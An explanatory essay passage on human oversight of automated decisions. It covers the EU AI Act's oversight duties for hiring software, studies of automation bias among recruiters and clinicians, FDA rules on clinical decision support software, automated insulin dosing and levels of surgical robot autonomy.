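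## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: oversight written into law, and whether it works

Most American rules on insurance denials specify who must sign the denial, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the companies that build the software. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone capable of overseeing it. The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk. Oversight has a fair chance of working in hiring because a recruiter can usually take another day to review an application.

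### What the recruiter must be able to do

Suppose Ines recruits for a logistics company that has received 2,000 applications for 20 planning jobs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how CV-screening software works. The software extracts each applicant's education, jobs and skills from the CV. It converts this information and the job description into lists of numbers, compares them, and gives higher scores to applicants who match the description more closely. Some tools use a rating from a large language model instead. The software then ranks the applicants and shows the top 150 to Ines, who decides whom to interview.

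The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces paragraph 4 of the provision, which lists what the provider must enable Ines to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limits and to notice when it malfunctions. She may need to know, for instance, that it often misreads CVs with two columns. She would also need figures for all applicants, because she could not tell from any single CV that the software had rejected everyone with a Portuguese degree.

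The person overseeing a hiring system must be able to interpret its output correctly. A score of 0.82 may look like an 82% chance that someone will be good at the job, when it only measures how closely a CV resembles a job description. The provider could show the overseer which parts of the CV affected the score most, or how changing one of them would change the score.

Ines must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". This matters most for the 1,850 people left off her shortlist, because excluding someone is as much an output as including them. A tool that hides the rejected applications therefore arguably fails this requirement, even if Ines can remove any of the 150 names she sees.

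Where appropriate, the system must have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For hiring software, a safe state presumably means that no rejection emails go out and people can still read the applications.

The oddest item on the list is that the provider must enable Ines to remain aware of automation bias. It can put a warning on the screen or hide the score until she has opened the CV, but it can't do much to keep her alert at the end of a long afternoon. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 relies on people having "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, interpret and, if necessary, stop systems they may not fully understand.

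Article 14 does not require Ines to use any of the listed abilities on a particular application, and it sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch.

### What the provider builds and what the employer adds

The provider can meet its duty by building safeguards into the product where technically feasible, by identifying safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. It could program the tool to show Ines ten randomly chosen rejections a day. Or it could write in the manual that recruiters should look at some rejections, which costs the provider almost nothing but makes the safeguard depend entirely on her employer.

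Many providers also build on another company's language model, which they may know little about. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, turned the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. A provider that uses a closed model may be unable to answer some of them, because the model's developer must give it only high-level documentation and keeps the fuller version for the authorities. The provider of the hiring tool is still legally responsible for the result. If the model's developer releases an update that changes the scores, Ines may notice the problem before anyone else does and have to wait for others to find the cause.

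The European Commission's *Article 26* requires her employer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time, although one could read it into "support". It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an employer who expects Ines to finish 150 files before lunch does not clearly break the rule.

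As the Act stood in May 2026, Article 26 also required the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and keep any logs under the employer's control for at least six months. If the employer had reason to think the tool posed a risk, it had to suspend the tool's use and inform the provider and the authorities. It also had to tell applicants about the tool, even if the software only assisted Ines. This improves on the GDPR, under which an applicant may hear nothing about the software if a person has properly reviewed his file.

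### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station's camera footage against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium camera identifies a visitor as a banned fan, one guard cannot turn him away based only on the match.

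EU or national lawmakers may waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these fields, because it may end in arrest or deportation. Article 26 has other protections for people whom the police look for in recorded footage. In the May 2026 text, the police need authorisation within 48 hours from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The exception is when they are first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match, though "solely" raises the same problem here as in the GDPR.

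### Tools that escape the high-risk rules

A provider can avoid all these duties if its tool falls under Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out the exemption for a tool that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting attachments into CVs and certificates
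- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of Ines's interview notes
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating applications

However, a listed tool is always high-risk if it profiles people. Ines's software profiles applicants by evaluating how well each one suits a job, so its provider cannot avoid this classification by claiming that the software merely prepares her decision. The rule prevents providers from arguing, as SCHUFA did, that a company which only supplies a score has decided nothing.

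The part of the software that reads CVs is harder to classify. The law firm Freshfields, in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But it also explains that a component stays outside the high-risk rules only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A CV reader that feeds the score does contribute. This seems right, because if the reader drops someone's diploma, the score will be wrong even if the rest of the software works well.

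Providers make this classification themselves. They must document their reasons before they sell the tool, and the May 2026 text also requires them to register it, but the authorities see the documentation only if they request it. A wrongly exempted tool could therefore filter applications for some time before anyone outside the company checks the reasoning.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of this binds Ines's employer yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain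 Articles 6, 14 and 26. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The amendment seems to have changed little in the oversight duties themselves. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes in Article 14, and the copy in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight.

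The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but it released only drafts, in May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) invited comments before a final version, and the companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a separate part on how human involvement affects classification. In early September, the Commission's website still listed the guidelines as drafts.

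There is less guidance on Article 14 itself. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, covers the article but uses a June 2024 text of the Act. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, but the standards bodies were behind schedule when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Companies have more time, but they still have to work out largely for themselves what effective oversight means.

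### Whether reviewers notice biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own science service, has tested whether professionals correct unfair software. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the study, by Gaudeul and colleagues. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.)

The researchers ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received AI recommendations, while others decided without them. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. If people could recognise unfair advice, they should have followed the fairer system more often, but the researchers found no such tendency.

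In these experiments, human review did not filter out bias, so an employer who bought the less fair system could not count on its recruiters to notice the problem. One explanation is that Ines, like a judge with a single risk score, can't see a pattern of bias in one file. She would have to compare hundreds of men and women with similar CVs to discover that the women's scores were too low.

The study's interviews and workshops suggest another explanation. Employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or the employees had only inferred them. More training in how the software works would not change this.

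*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. At that pace, Ines would need more than eight hours for her 2,000 applications. Many participants checked the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops explored how to design better screens and did not measure how many errors people caught.

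Like recruiters, doctors can rely too much on software, and they become less accurate when it gives them wrong advice. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, described in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), compared more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the person and the software together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in creative ones. It also tended to do worse where the software was better than the person, and better where the software was not.

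This comparison was demanding because Ines might decide better with the software than without it and still count as a loss if the software alone would have done even better. The studies also predate today's systems, but stronger software doesn't obviously make the finding obsolete and may make the problem worse.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the software makes a yes-or-no decision on each application, either to invite the applicant or to reject them, and Ines reviews every one. Call the software's error rate *e*. Ines overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs, which corrects them, and a share *f* of the right ones, which spoils them. The errors that remain are those she misses plus those she creates:

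final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the software gets 5% of 2,000 decisions wrong, so 100 are wrong and 1,900 are right. If a human reviewer overrides half of the wrong decisions, she corrects 50. If she also overrides 3% of the right ones, she adds 57 errors. The total rises from 100 errors to 107, or from 5% to 5.35%.

Ines did nothing absurd here. She caught half of the software's mistakes and left 97% of its correct decisions alone. But the software made 19 correct decisions for every mistake, so she introduced more errors than she caught.

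Her review corrects as many errors as it introduces when *eh* = (1 − *e*)*f*, or *h*/*f* = (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 5% error rate, she must therefore be 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If she still catches half of the errors, she must spoil no more than 2.6% of the correct decisions. If she still spoils 3%, she must catch at least 57% of the errors. For her review to reduce errors overall, more than half of her overrides must be right.

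The same reviewer can help or do harm, depending on the software. In the table, she is assumed to catch 50% of errors and overturn 3% of correct decisions, whichever software she reviews.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 2,000 decisions, no review | Errors after her review | Most correct decisions she could spoil without doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 248 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 100 | 107 | 2.6% |
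| 1% | 20 | 69 | 0.5% |

She removes more than a third of the errors when the software is poor, but more than triples them when it is very good. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, though the calculation does not prove that the same effect explains their results.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose the 50 errors Ines corrected were all strong applicants whom the software had rejected, and the 57 she created were all unnecessary interviews. The company would waste a few dozen hours, and 50 people would get the chance they deserved. Most people would call that a good review even though the error rate went up. They would call it a bad one if she had let weak applicants through and turned away strong ones.

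The formula also assumes that Ines reviews every decision. The EDPS suggests that systems display a confidence level for each output. Suppose the software marks 200 of its 2,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. If Ines reviews only those 200 with her usual accuracy, she corrects 30 errors and creates about 4. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 74, and she reviews only a tenth of the decisions. The 40 errors that the software did not mark as doubtful remain, and the EDPS warns that such systems' estimates of their own limits are often poor.

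### Measuring the reviewer

To use this formula, an employer needs *h* and *f*, which ordinary records do not contain. The records show that Ines overrode 107 outputs, but not that 57 of those overrides were mistakes. To find out how many errors she catches, the employer has to know in advance which outputs are wrong. The simplest way is to plant some wrong outputs, as the Dutch data protection authority proposes.

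Airports already test baggage screeners with a technique called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique as a model because it keeps people alert as well as measuring their performance.

Suppose the logistics company plants 40 invented applications with wrong outputs over a month, and Ines overrides 20 of them. Her *h* is about 50%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. To estimate *f*, the company also needs outputs it knows to be right, and many more of them, because *f* is small. If Ines wrongly overrides 12 out of 400, the estimate is 3%, and the plausible range is roughly 1.3% to 4.7%. The break-even point of 2.6% lies inside that range, so even this test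 would not settle whether her review helps. A company with several recruiters could pool their results, but it would then learn about the team rather than about Ines.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Catching an obvious error, such as a forklift driver shortlisted for a surgeon's job, doesn't show that a reviewer would catch subtler ones. In hiring, what counts as an error is also uncertain, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The best available substitute for that knowledge is probably to have two experienced recruiters judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores. Their shared verdict could also serve as the right answer when estimating *e*, although they may share the same prejudices.

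### The objection that oversight rules protect bad software

Ben Green made a more radical criticism in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He argued that rules requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide it. The rules may satisfy legal principles on paper, but he found no empirical evidence that they improve decisions. He also argued that they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because an agency can adopt a bad system, point to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. On this argument, an ineffective safeguard is worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the software itself.

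Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies. They use the term "humanwashing" for calling a product "human in the loop" to make it look safe without showing what the human achieves. They also doubt that the loop metaphor fits. It comes from control systems, where the controller receives information about the result and can adjust, but Ines receives no such information about the people she rejected.

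Australia's Robodebt scheme supports Green's case. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often generated debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many did not check them properly, partly because performance targets rewarded issuing more notices.

The argument is weaker against the AI Act than against some other rules, though. Article 22 of the GDPR gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer, but under the AI Act, even with a human reviewer, the provider of a high-risk system must still meet separate requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that persist despite those requirements. Still, one of the Article 6(3) exemptions depends on "proper human review", and a provider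 could interpret that phrase loosely. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but want to repair oversight instead of giving up on it. In a 2023 article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that combining a person with software can "foster the worst of both worlds". Ines might slow the software down and apply its criteria inconsistently, while its pace and rigid categories might keep her from considering applicants properly. If so, an employer has to test Ines and the software together, because it learns little by testing the software in the laboratory and training her in a classroom.

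In 2023, Johann Laux proposed treating the people who oversee AI systems as democracies treat officials. Democracies limit officials' powers and make them answerable to courts because they do not assume that officials are honest and competent. Laux applies this approach to oversight through six principles. Organisations should justify in writing why they use a system, rotate the people who oversee it, have more than one person make oversight decisions, and keep each body's mandate narrow. People affected should be able to go to court, and the organisation should publish how it organises oversight and the results of testing it.

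That last demand answers Green most directly, because an agency that had to publish its reviewers' results could not simply point out that it has reviewers. But Laux says his scheme would not guarantee risk-free AI systems, and the EDPS adds that it may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. For example, three recruiters who all know that the company prefers applicants without children may agree on the same biased decision.

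According to a summary by Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an individual overseer. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of herself (which excludes someone exhausted or drunk), and intend to reduce the risk. The first two correspond closely to Articles 14 and 26, which require the ability to override, an understanding of the system, training and authority. The Act covers fatigue only indirectly, through the employer's duty of support.

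The Act contains almost nothing about overseers' intentions. Yet the employees in the Joint Research Centre's study served their companies' interests, and the Robodebt staff served their targets, much like the case managers at naviHealth. Green seems right that such arrangements can satisfy a law that lists only the abilities overseers must have. That is a good reason to add rules on targets and published tests, but not to drop the duty to let Ines see and reverse the software's rejections, because without it she could do nothing about them even if she wanted to.

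### The Supervisor's remedies

The EDPS also assumes that adding a person is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harm. Its report, which offers practical advice and no legal interpretation, proposes many measures that differ considerably in what they could do for Ines.

Time and training are the least controversial. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that direct exposure to them can reduce automation bias. For Ines, this might mean studying 30 past applications that the software misread, with an explanation of each mistake, which would probably help her more than an hour on how language models work.

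Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. The EDPS cites one experiment in which they did, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation simple, and another in which they increased it. A fluent explanation can make a wrong score more convincing. For example, "limited experience in route planning" sounds like an assessment even if the software never processed the second page of the CV.

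Like the Dutch authority, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Doing this for all 2,000 applications would use up most of the time the company hoped to save, so it makes more sense to do it for a sample.

Adding a second reviewer, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, can reduce or increase errors, depending on whether an override needs one reviewer or both. Suppose Ines and an equally accurate colleague independently review 2,000 decisions by software with a 5% error rate. If either can override an output, together they catch 75% of the errors but wrongly change 5.9% of the correct decisions, leaving about 137 errors. If both must agree, they catch only 25% of the errors but change almost no correct decisions, leaving about 77. With Ines alone there were 107 errors, and with no reviewer there were 100.

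Under the Act's rule for face matches, either of two people can block action by refusing to confirm the match. As a result, more correct matches are missed, but fewer false ones are acted on. That tradeoff is reasonable when a false match may put an innocent person in a police cell, but it would be a poor general rule for hiring.

These figures also depend on the two reviewers judging independently. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second sees what the first decided, and reviewers who work in parallel without knowing each other's answer. If Ines's colleague simply follows her, the second review catches none of her mistakes. Article 14 requires the two people to verify a face match "separately", which suggests parallel review but doesn't clearly require it.

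Sampling takes less work, because people check only some of the decisions after the software has made them. The EDPS acknowledges that this comes too late for anyone already harmed and doesn't help people outside the sample. If an audit in June finds that the tool rejected good applicants in March, other people already have the jobs. The audit can still protect the next round of applicants if somebody has the power to change the tool. When an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

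The EDPS's most demanding suggestion is a presumption of automation, under which a deployer should treat a system as though it acted alone if reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. For the logistics company, this would mean asking whether the software is good enough to reject people without Ines, and replacing it if it isn't. This would remove much of the comfort that Green objects to, because nobody could defend weak software by saying that she reviews its decisions. The EDPS would go further with some products. It says employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, because it considers the technology too flawed for any reviewer to correct.

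It also calls for organisations to hear from the people affected, through appeals and simple ways to report errors. Ines might need ten minutes and a lot of luck to discover that the software had dropped a diploma from a CV. The applicant would see the error in seconds if the company showed her what the software had recorded.

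## Medical software and robots: from advice a doctor can check to action by the device

The EU's AI Act includes human oversight among its requirements for high-risk software. Oversight plays nearly the opposite role in American law on medical software, where a program may not be regulated as a medical device if a doctor can check its advice for herself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of this software, known as clinical decision support, in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The document is guidance, so it binds neither the agency nor the companies.

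### The four conditions

A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern of readings from a sensor
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a treatment guideline
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient
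- it enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she need not rely primarily on them

The last condition comes closest to final decision authority, because it concerns whether the doctor can reach her own view. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, list the data it uses, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient.

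In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses the patient's record and published guidelines to list treatments for kidney failure. The doctor can see which guideline the program applied, how the patient's details match it and whether a test result was missing. With enough time, she could draw up the list herself from the guideline.

In another example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance, but the doctor can't tell what information the program took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or which factors mattered most for this patient.

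The FDA expects explanations even from companies with proprietary software, so a doctor should learn more about the software than the Wisconsin judge learned about COMPAS. But the FDA may accept a summary of the general method, which isn't enough to recalculate a result.

The condition on images and sensors excludes much medical AI. A program may use a radiologist's written finding, but if it measures the tumour on the scan itself, it is a device. One blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA admits a continuum between them. For instance, it accepts a lung patient's average daily steps, but not hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen. The distinction makes practical sense because a doctor can question a radiologist's sentence more easily than a calculation across thousands of pixels.

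Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the exemption gives companies a reason to emphasise the human's role. It also depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but in its guidance it does not ask them to show that doctors actually catch the software's mistakes.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on changes of this size. The National Law Review adds that the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a citizen petition.

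The main change concerns software that recommends one option instead of a list. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency gives examples but does not define "clinically appropriate".

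This seems a step backwards for independent review, because a doctor who is shown one antibiotic instead of three can accept it without having to choose. The developer must also judge in advance that no reasonable alternative will exist, although that may depend on something the patient mentions during the consultation.

The FDA has not relaxed its position on urgent decisions. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, which it defines in roughly the usual way. It previously dealt with urgency under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA has still not said when a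 decision is time-critical.

In the examples, software that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart attack may benefit from the new leniency, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours does not. Similarly, software that helps choose a treatment path for chronic back pain may benefit, but not if it does so for a fresh injury. "Urgent" therefore covers more than split-second decisions, since a doctor could have time to read a lot in 24 hours.

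Software for urgent medical decisions remains legal, but the FDA can examine the product itself and doesn't have to count on the doctor to catch its errors. This resembles the presumption of automation that the European Data Protection Supervisor suggested for systems whose reviewers rely heavily on them.

### Forty clinicians and a torn ligament

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for the software's advice will use her own judgment. Most of the relevant experiments involve software that reads images, which is never exempt, but they are still a fair test of the assumption because the doctor can check the advice against the image.

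*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Each clinician diagnosed the same 200 knees twice, once with the software and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Both times they had the scan, the patient's history and the physical examination results. With the software, they also saw its diagnosis and confidence level. The researchers had shown them examples of the software's mistakes and warned them not to depend on it, especially when its confidence level was low.

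The researchers attributed an error to automation bias if the clinician had answered correctly without the software but answered incorrectly with it, and the software was wrong. Of the 290 errors in the assisted round, 132 met this definition.

Automation bias caused nearly half of the errors the clinicians made with the software, but they made far fewer errors with it than without it. They made 8,000 diagnoses in each round, and about 1,020 were wrong without the software, compared with 290 with it. The software corrected 833 errors and introduced 132.

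The clinicians also improved on the software, which alone was wrong about 9% of the time. They caught about 67% of its wrong diagnoses and wrongly changed only about 0.7% of its right ones. In the formula used for Ines's hiring decisions, this makes them roughly 100 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At a 9% error rate, review does more good than harm when that ratio is above about ten.

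Worryingly, clinicians did worse with the software's help than without it on scans where it displayed a confidence of only 25%, despite the warnings. The researchers later interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the software had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its doctors how much they depend on software.

The researchers suggested hiding the software's diagnosis on the 16 scans, out of 200, where it was most likely to mislead. They estimated that this would prevent about 42% of the misleading cases and lose only 3% of the corrections. They did not test the idea on clinicians, but assumed that each would give the same answer as in the unassisted round.

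### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse when they were given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

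The task may partly explain the difference from the knee study. A ligament is usually either torn or intact, but the boundary between two degrees of suspicion is less clear, so a radiologist has less reason to insist on her own answer. The knee clinicians had also seen the software's past mistakes before they began.

Experimenters need many software errors to measure how doctors respond to them, which makes the results hard to apply to a clinic. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a program called mdbrain. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm. Radiologists who see mistakes that often may grow suspicious of the software, but they may stop checking its output if it is wrong only once a month.

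The evidence that better explanations of the basis for the advice help doctors is poor. *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a 2024 experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. Local explanations mark the part of the image that mattered most, and global ones show similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also led them to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

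In another experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in December 2023, deliberately biased software reduced clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the loss was still about nine points when the software explained its predictions.

Doctors may catch more errors when they use exempt software, because they can compare a quoted guideline with the patient's record, whereas a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show why the patch matters. The FDA could check this by asking developers to test doctors with planted errors, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for other reviewers.

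### A glucose sensor in three stages

A doctor reading a scan can usually take another minute, but software that controls a patient's insulin has to act even when no one is awake.

Suppose Maya has type 1 diabetes. Her body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so she has to take it. Too little insulin damages the body over the years and can lead to an emergency within a day or so, while too much can make her lose consciousness. A sensor under the skin of her arm measures her glucose every five minutes.

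At first, a glucose sensor only shows a patient with diabetes a number, and she decides how to respond. If it is 62 milligrams per decilitre, she eats something, and if it is 210, she may take insulin.

The FDA still regulates much of the software that interprets such readings. In one of its examples, a program checks the readings every 30 minutes for signs of low glucose and notifies the patient's doctor. The program is a device because it analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision. A calculator that suggests Maya's mealtime dose from her glucose, food and planned exercise is also a device. She may have done that calculation several times a day for years, and might check it better than many doctors could, but the exemption does not cover advice to patients. The National Law Review reports that under a wellness policy revised in the same month, the FDA will not focus its oversight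 on some products that only measure glucose, if they meet certain criteria.

At the next stage, a pump gives Maya a small amount of insulin throughout the day, and software stops it when the sensor shows that her glucose is low or falling towards a low level. This is most useful at night, when she may sleep through an alarm. She is a human on the loop while she is awake but has no role while she is asleep. However, the software can only withhold insulin for a while. If it does so by mistake, her glucose will probably be too high for an hour or two, and she can correct it in the morning.

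At the last stage, the software also increases the insulin. It predicts Maya's glucose level and adjusts the dose after each reading, up to 288 times a day. She could not approve every dose herself, because at 30 seconds each, the approvals would take almost two and a half hours a day, and 96 would fall within eight hours of sleep.

The software in most such systems leaves her only one large decision, the insulin dose for a meal, and handles the rest. Injected insulin works more slowly than food raises blood sugar, so she has to tell the pump about the meal and approve the dose.

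Randomised trials have generally found that people using these systems spend more of the day in their target glucose range, often by around two hours, than people using a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. The trials do not compare the software with a person who carefully checks each dose, because nobody could keep that up in daily life.

### Choosing settings instead of doses

Maya and her doctor choose the settings. Depending on the system, these may include her target glucose level, her usual background dose, how much insulin she needs for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit of insulin lowers her glucose. If she sees her doctor every three months, the software can make about 26,000 adjustments between appointments, and a wrong setting may affect thousands of them.

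But reviewing settings has one advantage over reviewing cases. The doctor can look at three months of readings together and notice that Maya's glucose drops on most Tuesday nights after she swims, a pattern that approving a single dose would not reveal.

Maya is also in a better position than most of the reviewers in the earlier cases. She often learns within hours that a dose was wrong, while a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. No employer rewards her for agreeing with the pump, and she is the one who will feel ill if the dose is wrong. She can therefore have real control over the settings, even though she decides almost none of the doses.

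The manufacturer decides which settings exist, however, so if the pump offers three glucose targets, Maya can't choose a fourth. She can stop the pump, switch off the automatic adjustments, or take an extra dose, but she can't remove insulin already in her body, where it keeps working for several hours. If the pump gives a dose she would have refused, she can only counter it by eating sugar.

### When the sensor is wrong

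The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose when levels change quickly. If Maya sleeps on her arm, the pressure can also cause a falsely low reading. When the sensor only shows a number, she may eat a biscuit she doesn't need, or she may doubt the reading and prick her finger to check. When the sensor controls the pump, she may never see the reading.

A falsely high reading is most dangerous at the last stage. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers Maya's glucose by 50, and the software's target is 110. Her true level is 120, but the sensor shows 180. A simple calculation would give her 1.4 units when she needs 0.2, and her glucose would fall to about 50, which is dangerously low. Real systems limit doses and adjust them as new readings arrive, and they usually return to a preset rate if the signal disappears. But 180 is an ordinary reading, and if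 the next few are wrong in the same way, the software may have no way to detect the error.

Maya has a better chance of noticing, as long as she is awake. If she feels shaky while the screen shows 180, she can test her blood and stop the pump. Automation bias could keep her from doing so, because the sensor is normally right and shakiness has many other causes.

### How far a surgical robot acts alone

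An insulin pump makes many small adjustments and can partly make up for a bad one, but a surgical robot cannot undo a cut.

Surgical robots vary enormously in how much they do by themselves. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) includes simple tremor reduction, which filters the shake out of a surgeon's hand movements. At the other extreme, it imagines a robot that treats a beating heart by creating continuous lines of scar tissue, with the clinician relying on it entirely. *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robots that cut bone in knee operations, gives the usual range:

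| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement |
| Shared control | Steadies or restricts the movements | Moves the instrument together with the robot |
| Conditional autonomy | Carries out a task by itself | Chooses or approves the task, watches, and steps in if necessary |
| Full autonomy | Carries out the procedure by itself | Has no necessary part in it |

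Most robots in ordinary use are near the top of this table. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and that a surgeon controls every movement. The second claim is slightly too broad, because at least one FDA-cleared joint-replacement robot can mill bone along a path the surgeon approved beforehand. That surgeon makes her main decision before the cutting starts, much as Maya does when she chooses her settings.

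Experimental robots have gone further. *ArthroCut* mentions the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which, under supervision, stitched soft tissue in living animals more consistently than human surgeons. STAR later joined sections of small bowel in pigs and could recover from disturbances. But removing an organ requires many tasks besides stitching.

### Eight pig gallbladders

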